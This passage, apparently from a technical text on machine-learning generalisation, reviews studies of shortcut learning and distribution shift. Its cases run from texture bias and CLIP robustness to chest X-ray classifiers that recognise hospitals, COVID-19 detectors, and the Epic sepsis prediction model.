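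These results refute the idea that convolutional networks have a fixed preference for texture. Geirhos and colleagues had already attributed the preference to the training data, so the results correct how others have understood their work as much as what they wrote. Their measurements of how networks answer on mixed images are still valid, although some of the answers may have come from local shapes inside the textures. People and standard networks also still differ, since people kept 76 per cent of their accuracy without local shape, while the standard network kept 28 per cent.

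The evidence is less clear on how much a preference for shape helps on new data. Geirhos and colleagues found that training on repainted pictures made a network more accurate under almost every kind of distortion they tried, except blur, and they attributed the improvement to its use of shape. Burgert and colleagues cite later evidence that repainting may help for other reasons, and that neither a preference for shape nor one for texture reliably predicts how well a network generalises.

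The cues that networks use also differ between fields. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet50 from scratch in the standard way on five sets of medical images and five of satellite images. Networks for medical images generally relied more on colour than networks for photographs did, except on chest X-rays, which are grey. Networks for satellite images relied most on texture. Fields and residential areas have characteristic surface patterns but no fixed outline, so texture is a sensible cue for them, and suppressing it because of the 2018 result could easily make a classifier worse. The architecture and the basic training recipe were the same in each field, so the differences came largely from the images and the tasks.

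### Accuracy on old and new test sets

Although networks can use such different cues, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that equally accurate models often perform similarly on new kinds of picture. They tested more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to modern neural networks, on pictures from the training distribution and from a shifted one.

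One of the shifted sets was CIFAR-10.2, which other researchers built by closely following the procedure used for CIFAR-10. Models were less accurate on the new pictures, but their accuracy on CIFAR-10 predicted their accuracy on CIFAR-10.2 almost exactly. A straight line explained 99.7 per cent of the variation among 1,060 models. The figure was 98.4 per cent for satellite images from later years, for which Miller and colleagues used accuracy in the worst region. Larger models, longer training and more examples from the same source only moved a model along the line. People do about equally well on the old and new versions of CIFAR-10, so the models' drop in accuracy isn't simply due to harder pictures.

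The line is straight only after a change of scale. The function Φ gives the probability that a normally distributed number lies less than a given number of standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ reverses it, so an accuracy of 84.1 per cent becomes 1 and 97.7 per cent becomes 2. Miller and colleagues show how a straight line can arise on this scale in a simple model. Two equally common classes form round clouds of points in d dimensions, centred at μ and −μ, with a spread of σ in every direction. A linear classifier with weights θ then has the accuracy

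Φ(θ·μ / (σ‖θ‖)).

In the shifted data, the spread is γσ and the centre of the first class is αμ + βΔ, where Δ is a random direction of length 1. The second centre is the mirror image of the first. The new accuracy is therefore

Φ((α θ·μ + β θ·Δ) / (γσ‖θ‖)).

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is nearly at right angles to any fixed one, so the term with θ·Δ almost disappears. What remains is

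Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(old accuracy).

If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 97.7 per cent accuracy on the old data has about 91.9 per cent accuracy on the new data, and one with 84.1 per cent has about 75.8 per cent. Both models lose accuracy, but the better one stays ahead.

The argument fails if the change is aligned with the cues the classifier uses, because θ·Δ is then no longer small. Reversing the colours of the digits is such a change for a network that goes by colour. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that noisy data and irrelevant features can be enough to make the two accuracies negatively correlated, and that shortcuts can also lead to this.

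Miller and colleagues also found exceptions. In one dataset, models look for tumours in tissue samples, and the shifted test comes from a hospital that supplied no training data. Models with 95 per cent accuracy on the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, no better than guessing, to 95 per cent on the new one. Strong data augmentation reduced this spread but did not remove it. Adding random noise to CIFAR-10 pictures also broke the pattern, and a straight line then explained only 44 per cent of the variation in accuracy. When the noise varied across pixels in the same way as the pictures, the figure rose to 93 per cent.

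A high score on familiar data is therefore good evidence that a classifier will handle some changes in its images, but almost no evidence that it will handle others. An engineer can't tell from the score which kind of change is coming.

### Pretraining and the robustness of CLIP

Unlike more examples from the same source, examples from elsewhere sometimes lift a model above the line. Miller and colleagues fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet on other tasks, and the networks became more accurate on both old and new data. On CIFAR-10 and the satellite images they stayed on the same line as networks trained from scratch, but on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras they followed a different one. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet shows animals from many viewpoints, which helps with cameras in new places, whereas satellite images are always taken from above.

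ImageNet networks that were never fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 could still classify its pictures, because its classes also occur in ImageNet. Their accuracy dropped less on the new versions of the test set than the usual line predicts. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from fitting peculiarities of the original CIFAR-10 pictures.

CLIP can also classify pictures without task-specific training, by comparing them with written descriptions of the classes. Researchers disagree about whether its robustness comes mainly from its large and varied training data. Miller and colleagues tried two CLIP models in the CIFAR-10 test, and both were only slightly above the usual line and below the ImageNet networks that had not trained on CIFAR-10. Captions and web-scale data therefore gave no special advantage on this shift.

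Burgert and colleagues give more credit to the captions. CLIP came closest to people in their experiments, and they suggest that learning to match pictures with captions makes a network rely more on meaning and less on surface detail. But CLIP differs from the standard ResNet50 in its data, training objective and architecture. DeiT, which trained without captions, kept 73 per cent of its accuracy without local shape, compared with 76 per cent for CLIP, so captions aren't necessary for most of the improvement over the standard network.

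Varied training data can also make a test easier without making the model better at handling unfamiliar inputs. If the training set contains many sketches, sketches are no longer out-of-distribution for that model. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to change the data, the captions and the architecture one at a time. Fine-tuning also matters. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which pretrained models gained accuracy during fine-tuning but lost some of their advantage over the usual line.

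### Visual errors that remain in 2026

The strongest models of 2026 can answer a wide range of questions about pictures, but still make mistakes that most people would not. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 language models on 544 easy questions, some with pictures and some without. The five best answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try, but their average fell to 85.8 per cent when they had to be right consistently over repeated tries and four closely related versions of a question.

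Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with visual perception than with text. One question is how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam, and another is what colour the third letter of each word in a neon sign is. To answer, a model has to find the right items and check each one, which is a different task from choosing between the shape of a cat and the skin of an elephant.

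*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports larger gaps on 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. The best of eight models, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, solved 65.6 per cent within three tries. It solved 83.4 per cent of the questions about fine differences but only 27.5 per cent of those about counting. These scores do not measure the error rate on everyday pictures, because Su and colleagues removed questions that models already answered reliably. Kelly and colleagues likewise built their test from questions that at least one model had got wrong.

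Models trained on larger and more varied datasets still have visual weaknesses, but neither benchmark tests whether the errors come from unfamiliar pictures, reliance on a poor cue or something else. Su and colleagues say that their scores show gaps in ability but not what causes them, and that it would take a training experiment to find out whether more data would close a gap.

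## Chest X-rays: classifiers that recognise the hospital

In the tests by Miller and colleagues, accuracy on data from the training hospitals poorly predicted accuracy on tissue samples from a hospital that had supplied no training data. Hospitals use different scanners, process their images differently and treat different patients, so a network can often identify an image's hospital. This does little harm if every hospital has the same share of sick patients. If one hospital has a much larger share than the others, recognising it is an easy way to predict disease.

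### Pneumonia at three hospital systems

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2 per cent at Mount Sinai Hospital, 1.2 per cent at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center and 1.0 per cent in a network of hospitals in Indiana. The researchers fine-tuned convolutional networks, pretrained on ImageNet, on images from NIH, Mount Sinai or both. They tested each model on new images from the hospitals that had supplied its training data and, as a form of external validation, on images from hospitals that had not.

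They measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen image with pneumonia higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Trained on | Tested on NIH | Tested on Mount Sinai | Tested on both together | Tested on Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
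| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 when tested on both together. But on NIH or Mount Sinai images alone, it did no better than the network trained only on that hospital's images. Its high score came from comparisons between images from different hospitals.

Going by the overall rates of pneumonia, about 91 per cent of the pneumonia images in the joint test came from Mount Sinai, and about 80 per cent of the images without pneumonia came from NIH. If we pick one image of each kind at random, there is therefore about a 73 per cent chance that the pneumonia image is from Mount Sinai and the other is from NIH. A rule that scores images by hospital alone, with Mount Sinai higher, ranks all these pairs correctly. It ties on pairs from a single hospital, which count as half right, so its AUC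 is about 0.86. Zech and colleagues measured 0.861 for such a rule. The trained network reached 0.931 overall but only 0.805 and 0.733 inside the two hospitals, so it must have ranked nearly all of these Mount Sinai and NIH pairs correctly.

A network trained to recognise the hospital correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 from Mount Sinai and 737 of 771 from Indiana. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture to mark the patient's left or right side. Covering the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. They suggest that small differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images leave traces across the whole picture.

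To test whether differences in disease rates cause the problem, the researchers built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. Five per cent of the patients in every set had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied.

| Pneumonia at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC at Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
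| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the two training hospitals, the network did about as well in Indiana as at those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, its score rose at the training hospitals and fell in Indiana, from 0.732 to 0.641. The rise is well established, but the fall is less certain because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images and the 95 per cent confidence intervals for the two Indiana scores overlap. In the main experiment, the network trained on both hospitals did better in Indiana than the networks trained on one. Pooling the data may have made the network somewhat more useful at other hospitals, while raising its score at the training hospitals far more than that improvement justified.

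For screening patients, Zech and colleagues set the threshold of the network trained on both hospitals low enough to catch at least 95 per cent of pneumonia cases. The network then wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the images without pneumonia in the joint test, and 77 per cent of those from Indiana.

Some of this loss has causes other than the network's choice of cue. A program labelled Mount Sinai's X-rays from radiologists' reports, counting pneumonia as present even when the radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility. The same X-ray could therefore get different labels at different hospitals, which is a concept shift. The patients also differed. Most Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while everyone in the Indiana data was an outpatient.

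### COVID-19 images from one source, all others from another

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups published networks that seemed to detect the disease in chest X-rays. Many had trained their networks on one collection of images from patients with COVID-19 and a separate collection from patients without it, so any consistent difference between the collections predicted the label perfectly. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) calls this worst-case confounding.

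They recreated such a dataset, taking the positive images from a collection of 408 X-rays that others had gathered from scientific articles and websites, and the negative ones from the NIH collection of 112,120. Networks trained on these images did well on held-out images from the same two sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

DeGrave and colleagues had expected the Spanish images to make a better training set, because both classes came from one region and were published by one research team. But networks trained on them also did well on held-out Spanish images and poorly on the first dataset. The negative images came from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, and the two classes covered different periods, so a network could still use these differences to tell them apart.

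They also tested other explanations for the loss. Simpler models, including a logistic regression on fixed image features, had the same problem, so the network's flexibility was not the cause. The loss might also have come from a difference in what the labels meant. Articles tend to print X-rays with visible signs of disease, whereas the Spanish labels came from laboratory tests, which can be positive when the lungs look normal. But the loss remained when the researchers counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19.

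To find out which cues the networks used, the researchers first made saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also frequently highlighted left and right markers, arrows, the edges of the image and the diaphragm, none of which radiologists routinely use to look for COVID-19.

The researchers then trained generative networks to make negative images resemble positive ones, and vice versa. These networks changed the density of the lungs, as disease does, but also added or removed markers and changed the brightness of the borders. The original classifiers reliably assigned the altered images to the opposite class.

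Finally, DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays by hand. When they swapped the markers of one positive and one negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the negative image and fell to about 1/280 of their former value for the positive one. Swapping 1,000 random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving the shoulders in a negative image up to the top corners, where they tended to be in positive images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from single examples, but unlike the maps, they show directly that a medically irrelevant change alters the prediction.

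These models probably did little direct harm to patients. DeGrave told the University of Washington's Allen School (2021) that their clinical use was likely "rare or nonexistent", since doctors usually diagnose COVID-19 with a laboratory test. At least one, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but it is unclear whether they used it for patients or only for research.

### What a held-out test can measure

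A test on held-out images from the same sources cannot reveal such a shortcut. If every X-ray with COVID-19 has an arrow on it and no other X-ray does, a classifier that detects the arrow scores as well as one that detects disease in the lungs, however large the test is.

Held-out data can reveal that a network relies on recognising the hospital if every source contains both classes. Mount Sinai and NIH each had patients with and without pneumonia, so Zech and colleagues could calculate the AUC within each hospital and see that the combined AUC of 0.931 overstated the network's ability. This check is impossible with the COVID-19 images because neither source has both classes. DeGrave and Janizek therefore advise that each institution in a study collect both positive and negative images, as Physics World reports in *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*.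 If disease rates still differ between institutions, the shortcut remains, but the network also sees examples that contradict it.

External validation reveals the arrow rule when the test includes a hospital whose X-rays have no arrows, but it misses shortcuts that also work at the new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex, and the direction from which the X-ray was taken, at hospitals they had not trained on. Such features may be linked to COVID-19 at both sites, so some of the performance that remained at the new hospital could also come from shortcuts. The researchers conclude that only a minority of the original performance came from real signs of disease. They inferred this from the two findings and did not measure the share directly.

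Collapsed lung, or pneumothorax, is a clearer example. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, so X-rays labelled pneumothorax often show one. A network that relies on the drain could do well at every hospital in a study. As Zech and colleagues point out, it might then miss the condition in an emergency department, where patients arrive before anyone has inserted a drain. To detect this problem, a tester has to test the network separately on patients without drains.

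### Ten networks that differ only in the random seed

In the COVID-19 data, differences between the sources strongly favoured the shortcut, whichever network was trained. Not all failures have this cause. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) reports that networks trained with the same data, architecture and settings often fail differently when only the random seed changes. The seed is the number that determines random choices such as the starting weights. It is therefore part of the inductive bias, although nobody chooses it for the rule it will produce.

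In one test, D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned a network ten times to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. They tested all ten versions on images from the four types of camera in the training data and from a fifth type that was new. The AUCs varied more on the 287 images from the new camera than on the 3,712 standard test images, and the smaller sample probably does not explain the difference (p = 0.007). They also compared the calibration of two versions, meaning how well their predicted probabilities matched the actual frequency of disease. The two versions' calibration was nearly identical for the familiar cameras but clearly different for the new one.

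D'Amour and colleagues repeated the experiment with ten versions of a network that classifies skin conditions, and compared their accuracy across skin types. The versions differed more in accuracy within some skin types than overall. For the 798 images of one type, chance was an unlikely explanation (p = 0.03), but for the other three types they checked, chance could easily account for the variation. With four comparisons, one result at this level is weak evidence, and the researchers call the analysis exploratory.

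Their results on ordinary photographs are much clearer. Fifty ResNet-50 networks averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy on the standard ImageNet test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions of the pictures they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A network's rank on the standard test barely predicted its rank on the pixelated pictures.

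A hospital therefore cannot assume that a published evaluation of one trained network applies to a retrained copy, even if both score the same on the standard test. D'Amour and colleagues recommend testing models in the clinical settings and on the patients they are meant for. A test on the new camera could also help an engineer choose among the ten versions, which the standard test cannot do.

### Newer datasets and foundation models

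*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports the same problem in networks trained on one public dataset and tested on others. Every architecture did well on the dataset it was trained on and consistently poorly on the others. The AUC fell less than measures that depend on a fixed decision threshold. The networks usually still detected most of the disease but raised many more false alarms, as the pneumonia network did in Indiana. Changing the architecture made little difference, so the paper attributes the failures mainly to the datasets.

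Better data collection can remove some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks built to test whether one image property, such as sharpness or contrast, predicts the COVID-19 label. Sharpness and contrast both predicted it in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. The method finds only shortcuts that someone has thought to look for. More data does not always help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs*. The paper describes shortcuts as a major reason why a review one year into the pandemic found so few clinically usable models.

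Medical foundation models, large networks pretrained on many images for others to adapt to their own tasks, can also be sensitive to where an image was made, even though they have seen material from more places. *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences* (2025) tested ten such models on images of tumour tissue. A foundation model turns each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, with similar embeddings for images it treats as similar. In nine of the ten models, which 200 images had the embeddings closest to a given image's depended more on its medical centre than on its type of cancer.

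The study summarises this in a robustness index, which is above 1 when biological features outweigh the differences between centres. Only Virchow2 scored above 1, at 1.2, compared with 0.93 for its predecessor. But Phikon-v2 scored 0.74, lower than the original Phikon's 0.84.

An embedding that reveals the medical centre becomes a problem when someone trains a classifier on it using data in which centre and diagnosis are linked. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench* (2025) reports that the classification errors in the study of ten models were attributable to similarities between images from the same centre. It also describes a study of 20 models by Kömen and colleagues, in which models with more training data tended to be more robust (a correlation of 0.69) but none was fully robust. Standardising the tissue's stain colours and correcting the embeddings did not eliminate the loss of accuracy between centres.

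Similar evidence exists for models trained on images and text. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) lists the chest drain as a typical shortcut for pneumothorax. It also cites an analysis of several CLIP-based models, which reported similar findings and found that all the models were poorly calibrated. Pretraining on broader data seems to reduce dependence on the source in some models, but it does not replace testing at the hospital that will use them.

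### When an easy cue is partly right

A network trained on scientific images can also learn an easy cue that has nothing to do with the hospital. *Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of image of the same prostate tissue. One was an ordinary colour picture of stained tissue, the kind pathologists use. The other measured how strongly the tissue absorbed infrared light at ten wavelengths, which reveals its chemistry. The researchers trained a ResNet50 from scratch on each kind to recognise tumours, and tested it on patients outside the training set.

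The infrared images contain more information, but the network trained on them was less accurate on new patients, at 76.4 per cent compared with 83.9 per cent for stained tissue. To check whether the infrared images lacked important information, Oh and colleagues used another network to convert them into artificial stained images. A classifier trained on those reached 83.2 per cent, so the infrared images must have contained most of the useful information.

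The network had made little use of the arrangement of the tissue. When the researchers replaced each infrared image with its average spectrum, removing all spatial detail, and retrained the network, accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point. The same change lowered accuracy on the stained images by more than 20 points. Their explanation resembles gradient starvation. The spectrum alone is enough to classify 82.6 per cent of the training images, so little training signal remains for learning shapes, and the network fits many of the remaining images with cues that fail on new patients. It did especially badly on small tumours, which barely change the average spectrum.

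Here the simplicity bias does harm even without a change of hospital. It is hard to correct because the easy cue is a real sign of disease, so methods that suppress the spectrum also remove useful evidence. Oh and colleagues tried about twenty general remedies, including other architectures and several methods designed to prevent shortcuts, and the best added four percentage points. Combining the infrared images with the artificial stained images worked better and reached 84.7 per cent.

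An ordinary held-out test would have shown 76.4 per cent accuracy and no sign of a problem, because only the comparison with stained tissue showed that a better rule was available. The study does not establish how often this happens in other sciences. It used tissue from 14 patients, so the accuracies have wide margins of error. Experts also drew the labels from the stained images, which may have favoured the networks trained on those images. Oh and colleagues also cite work on infrared images with a label for every pixel, in which spatial context did improve accuracy.

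### Cues that are valid at one hospital

A hospital needs a model that works on its own patients, so a cue that holds there is arguably legitimate even if it fails elsewhere. Doctors also take into account how common a disease is among their patients. Suppose a shadow on the lung is ten times as likely with pneumonia as without it. At Mount Sinai's rate of 34.2 per cent, a patient with the shadow has an 84 per cent chance of pneumonia. At the NIH rate of 1.2 per cent, the chance is 11 per cent. A model that gave both patients the same probability would be wrong about at least one of them. DeGrave told the Allen School that when a network infers a patient's age and predicts more COVID-19 in older people, the shortcut "is not wrong per se", but doctors would not expect it and could not see it.

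This reply justifies adjusting the probabilities to the hospital, but not the pneumonia network's high score, because knowing the hospital can't help decide which of its patients are ill. Training on both hospitals had brought no clear benefit within either one.

Training on X-rays from a single hospital does not remove the problem either. Zech and colleagues trained a network to tell whether portable X-rays at Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department, and it classified all 6,254 test images correctly. The departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only when they looked at the images afterwards. Pneumonia was more common in X-rays from the wards (41.1 per cent) than in those from the emergency department (32.8 per cent), so the type of scanner helps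 to predict pneumonia.

Whether that cue is useful depends on what the doctor already knows. A doctor on the ward knows where the patient is and may have ordered a portable scan because the patient seemed very ill. If the network raises its estimate because the scan was portable, the doctor may take the higher estimate as new evidence from the lungs and count the same fact twice. D'Amour and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a skin cancer classifier relied on the ink marks that doctors draw around suspicious spots. The marks are good evidence of cancer, but they appear only after a doctor has made the judgement that the classifier is supposed to help with.

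A local cue is therefore defensible if it will be available when the model is used, adds something the doctor does not already know, and stays linked to the disease. That link can break even within one hospital, for instance when the emergency department buys the same scanners as the wards. Engineers who want a model to use the local rate of disease can enter it as a separate number, which staff can see and correct when it changes.

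## Sepsis alerts: a risk score when patients and practice change

Much of the Epic Sepsis Model's apparent accuracy came from judgements that clinicians had already made, as with the skin cancer classifier that relied on doctors' ink marks. Hundreds of American hospitals have used the model to warn staff about sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. About one in three patients who die in US hospitals has sepsis. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, so a warning is most useful before anyone has recognised the condition.

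### What the score predicts

Epic Systems, which sells record-keeping software to hospitals, released the model in 2018. It uses a patient's electronic record to calculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes during a hospital stay. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) lists inputs that include demographic details, laboratory results, radiology and medication. The model is a penalised logistic regression, a linear classifier trained with a penalty on large weights. Epic trained it on pooled records from three health organisations. Each hospital chooses the score that triggers an alert, and Epic recommended a value between 5 and 8.

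Epic labelled every case that a hospital had billed as sepsis as a sepsis case in the training data, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. It dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, objects that hospitals bill differently and that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. A patient whose sepsis nobody recognised would probably be labelled as not having it.

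### 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan

In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays between December 2018 and October 2019 at the University of Michigan's hospitals, which had supplied none of the training data. They defined sepsis by federal surveillance criteria, or by a diagnosis code together with signs of inflammation and organ failure, rather than by billing codes alone. By this definition, sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 7 per cent.

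The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At Michigan's threshold of 6, it triggered alerts in 6,971 stays (18 per cent) but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases (67 per cent). The 843 cases it flagged made up 12 per cent of the flagged stays, so staff would have to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis. Only 183 of the flagged patients with sepsis had not already received timely antibiotics, so an alert could have brought treatment forward in about one flagged stay in 38.

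The model has also performed poorly outside Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies of the model and found an average AUC of 0.65. Results varied between sites far more than chance would explain.

### Before and after the doctor's order

The timing of the scores explains much of the gap between good and bad results. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) examined 77,582 hospital stays in Michigan and calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time leaving out more of the later scores. They assumed that a clinician already suspected sepsis if there was an order for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test.

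| Scores included | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores before the criteria and before the first order | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Sepsis occurred in 4.9 per cent of these stays, so an alert before the first order gave staff almost no information. In 85 per cent of the sepsis cases, clinicians placed such an order before the patient met the criteria. In a news release quoted by Becker's Hospital Review, Jenna Wiens, one of the researchers, said she and her colleagues suspected that some of the model's data encode "clinician suspicion that the patient has sepsis". An Epic spokesperson told Becker's that other organisations, with different workflows, had published evidence that the model improved patients' outcomes.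 Both claims could be true, because a reminder can speed up treatment that a doctor is already considering.

Early scores are also based on fewer test results, which would make any model less accurate. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because a later version of the model lost little accuracy in a similar evaluation.

### More alerts from fewer patients

When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, alerts rose quickly. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted alerts in four health systems, allowing at most one per patient per day. Three weeks before the hospitals' first COVID-19 cases, 953 of 10,159 patients (9 per cent) triggered an alert on an average day. Three weeks after the first cases, 1,363 of 6,634 patients (21 per cent) did. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting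 its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many.

Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients with alerts only to 14 per cent. The rest of the increase must have come from patients who were sicker than those before the pandemic, or who received higher risk scores without being sicker.

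Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so these counts don't show how many of the additional alerts were wrong. Some may have been correct, since more than a quarter of the patients in hospital with COVID-19 in the first wave needed intensive care or died. An alert could correctly indicate danger and still prompt the wrong response, because many hospitals had designed their sepsis procedures for bacterial infections. Even correct alerts are a burden when there are too few nurses to answer them.

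### How much of this is inductive bias?

Epic dated sepsis from the clinician's action, so a treatment order was almost part of the label. Any learner that fitted those records well would have used this shortcut, as it would have used colour in Colored MNIST, so a preference for simple rules is not needed to explain why the model did. Inductive bias had more influence on how the model combined its inputs. A logistic regression adds up separate contributions, so it cannot weigh a fast pulse differently after an operation than during a fever unless an engineer adds an input for that combination.

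A covariate shift, such as the change in patients after hospitals cancelled operations, does not necessarily make a rule wrong. If the rule works for every kind of patient, it correctly raises more alerts on a sicker ward. Inductive bias matters when new patients have readings, or combinations of readings, that were rare in training, as it did for the toy car after two seconds.

Under a pure concept shift, even the best rule for the old data can fail. Suppose two hospitals each give antibiotics to a fifth of their patients, and 7.6 per cent of patients at each have sepsis. The first hospital gives antibiotics mainly when doctors suspect an infection, so 30 per cent of treated patients and 2 per cent of the others have sepsis. The second gives them mainly as a routine precaution before surgery, and 4 per cent of treated patients and 8.5 per cent of the others have sepsis. If the antibiotic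 order is the only input, the best rule for the first hospital gives treated patients the higher score. Its AUC is 0.82 there and 0.45 at the second hospital, which is worse than guessing. A different learner would not help, because the first hospital's records do not show that the order is related to sepsis differently elsewhere.

A poor label is a separate problem, because a model can predict it accurately and still be of little use. Even Sepsis-3, a clinical definition common in research, may mark the onset too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey in which 153 clinicians read descriptions based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. A model that predicts Sepsis-3 two hours ahead would therefore give its warning about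 five hours after the clinicians would have started antibiotics. Singh accepts that Epic's analysis was correct by Epic's own definition, so part of the gap between 0.63 and the company's figures comes from a disagreement about what to predict.

These causes overlap in the real records, and no study has measured how much each contributed. The fall to 0.47 is strong evidence that the model relied on the shortcut, which helped it predict the label in training. The pandemic counts show that the patients changed, but not whether the relation between their readings and sepsis also changed.

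### The redesigned model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses gradient-boosted trees, a series of small decision trees in which each new tree corrects the earlier ones' errors. This lets it represent combinations that the first version could not. Epic also replaced the billing label with Sepsis-3 and let hospitals train the model further on their own records. By August 2025, 95 health organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the original.

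*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, each of which had adapted the model to its own patients. To compare the systems, the researchers set each one's threshold so that the model flagged 60 per cent of sepsis cases before onset.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
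|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before sepsis onset | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Score needed to flag 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged visits with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version did better than the original in every system and on every measure. On the same visits, the original's AUC before onset ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The new version's AUC fell by at most 0.03 when the researchers removed scores from after the first relevant order, so it depends much less than the original on clinicians having already acted. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from the trees, because the label and the training data changed at the same time.

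The model did best where more patients already had sepsis in the emergency department, and less well in the two systems that were each a single large specialist hospital. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that sepsis that develops during a hospital stay is harder to predict, especially in patients with complex illnesses. The model gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. In Michigan, this excluded 30 per cent of the sepsis cases from the test.

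The Sepsis-3 label also depends partly on clinicians' decisions. In this study, a patient counted as having sepsis only if someone had ordered a culture and given antibiotics, so untreated sepsis was labeled as no sepsis.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested a locally trained copy on 198,494 visits to the Mass General Brigham hospitals in and around Boston. Its AUC was 0.89 for Sepsis-3, 0.94 for a definition based on Medicare's quality rules and 0.85 for one used in public health surveillance. Much of this accuracy came from distinguishing patients sent home from the emergency department, among whom sepsis was very rare, from other patients. About 68 per cent of the visits ended with the patient being sent home in this way. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC for Sepsis-3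 was only 0.75. Pooling X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH had inflated a score in much the same way.

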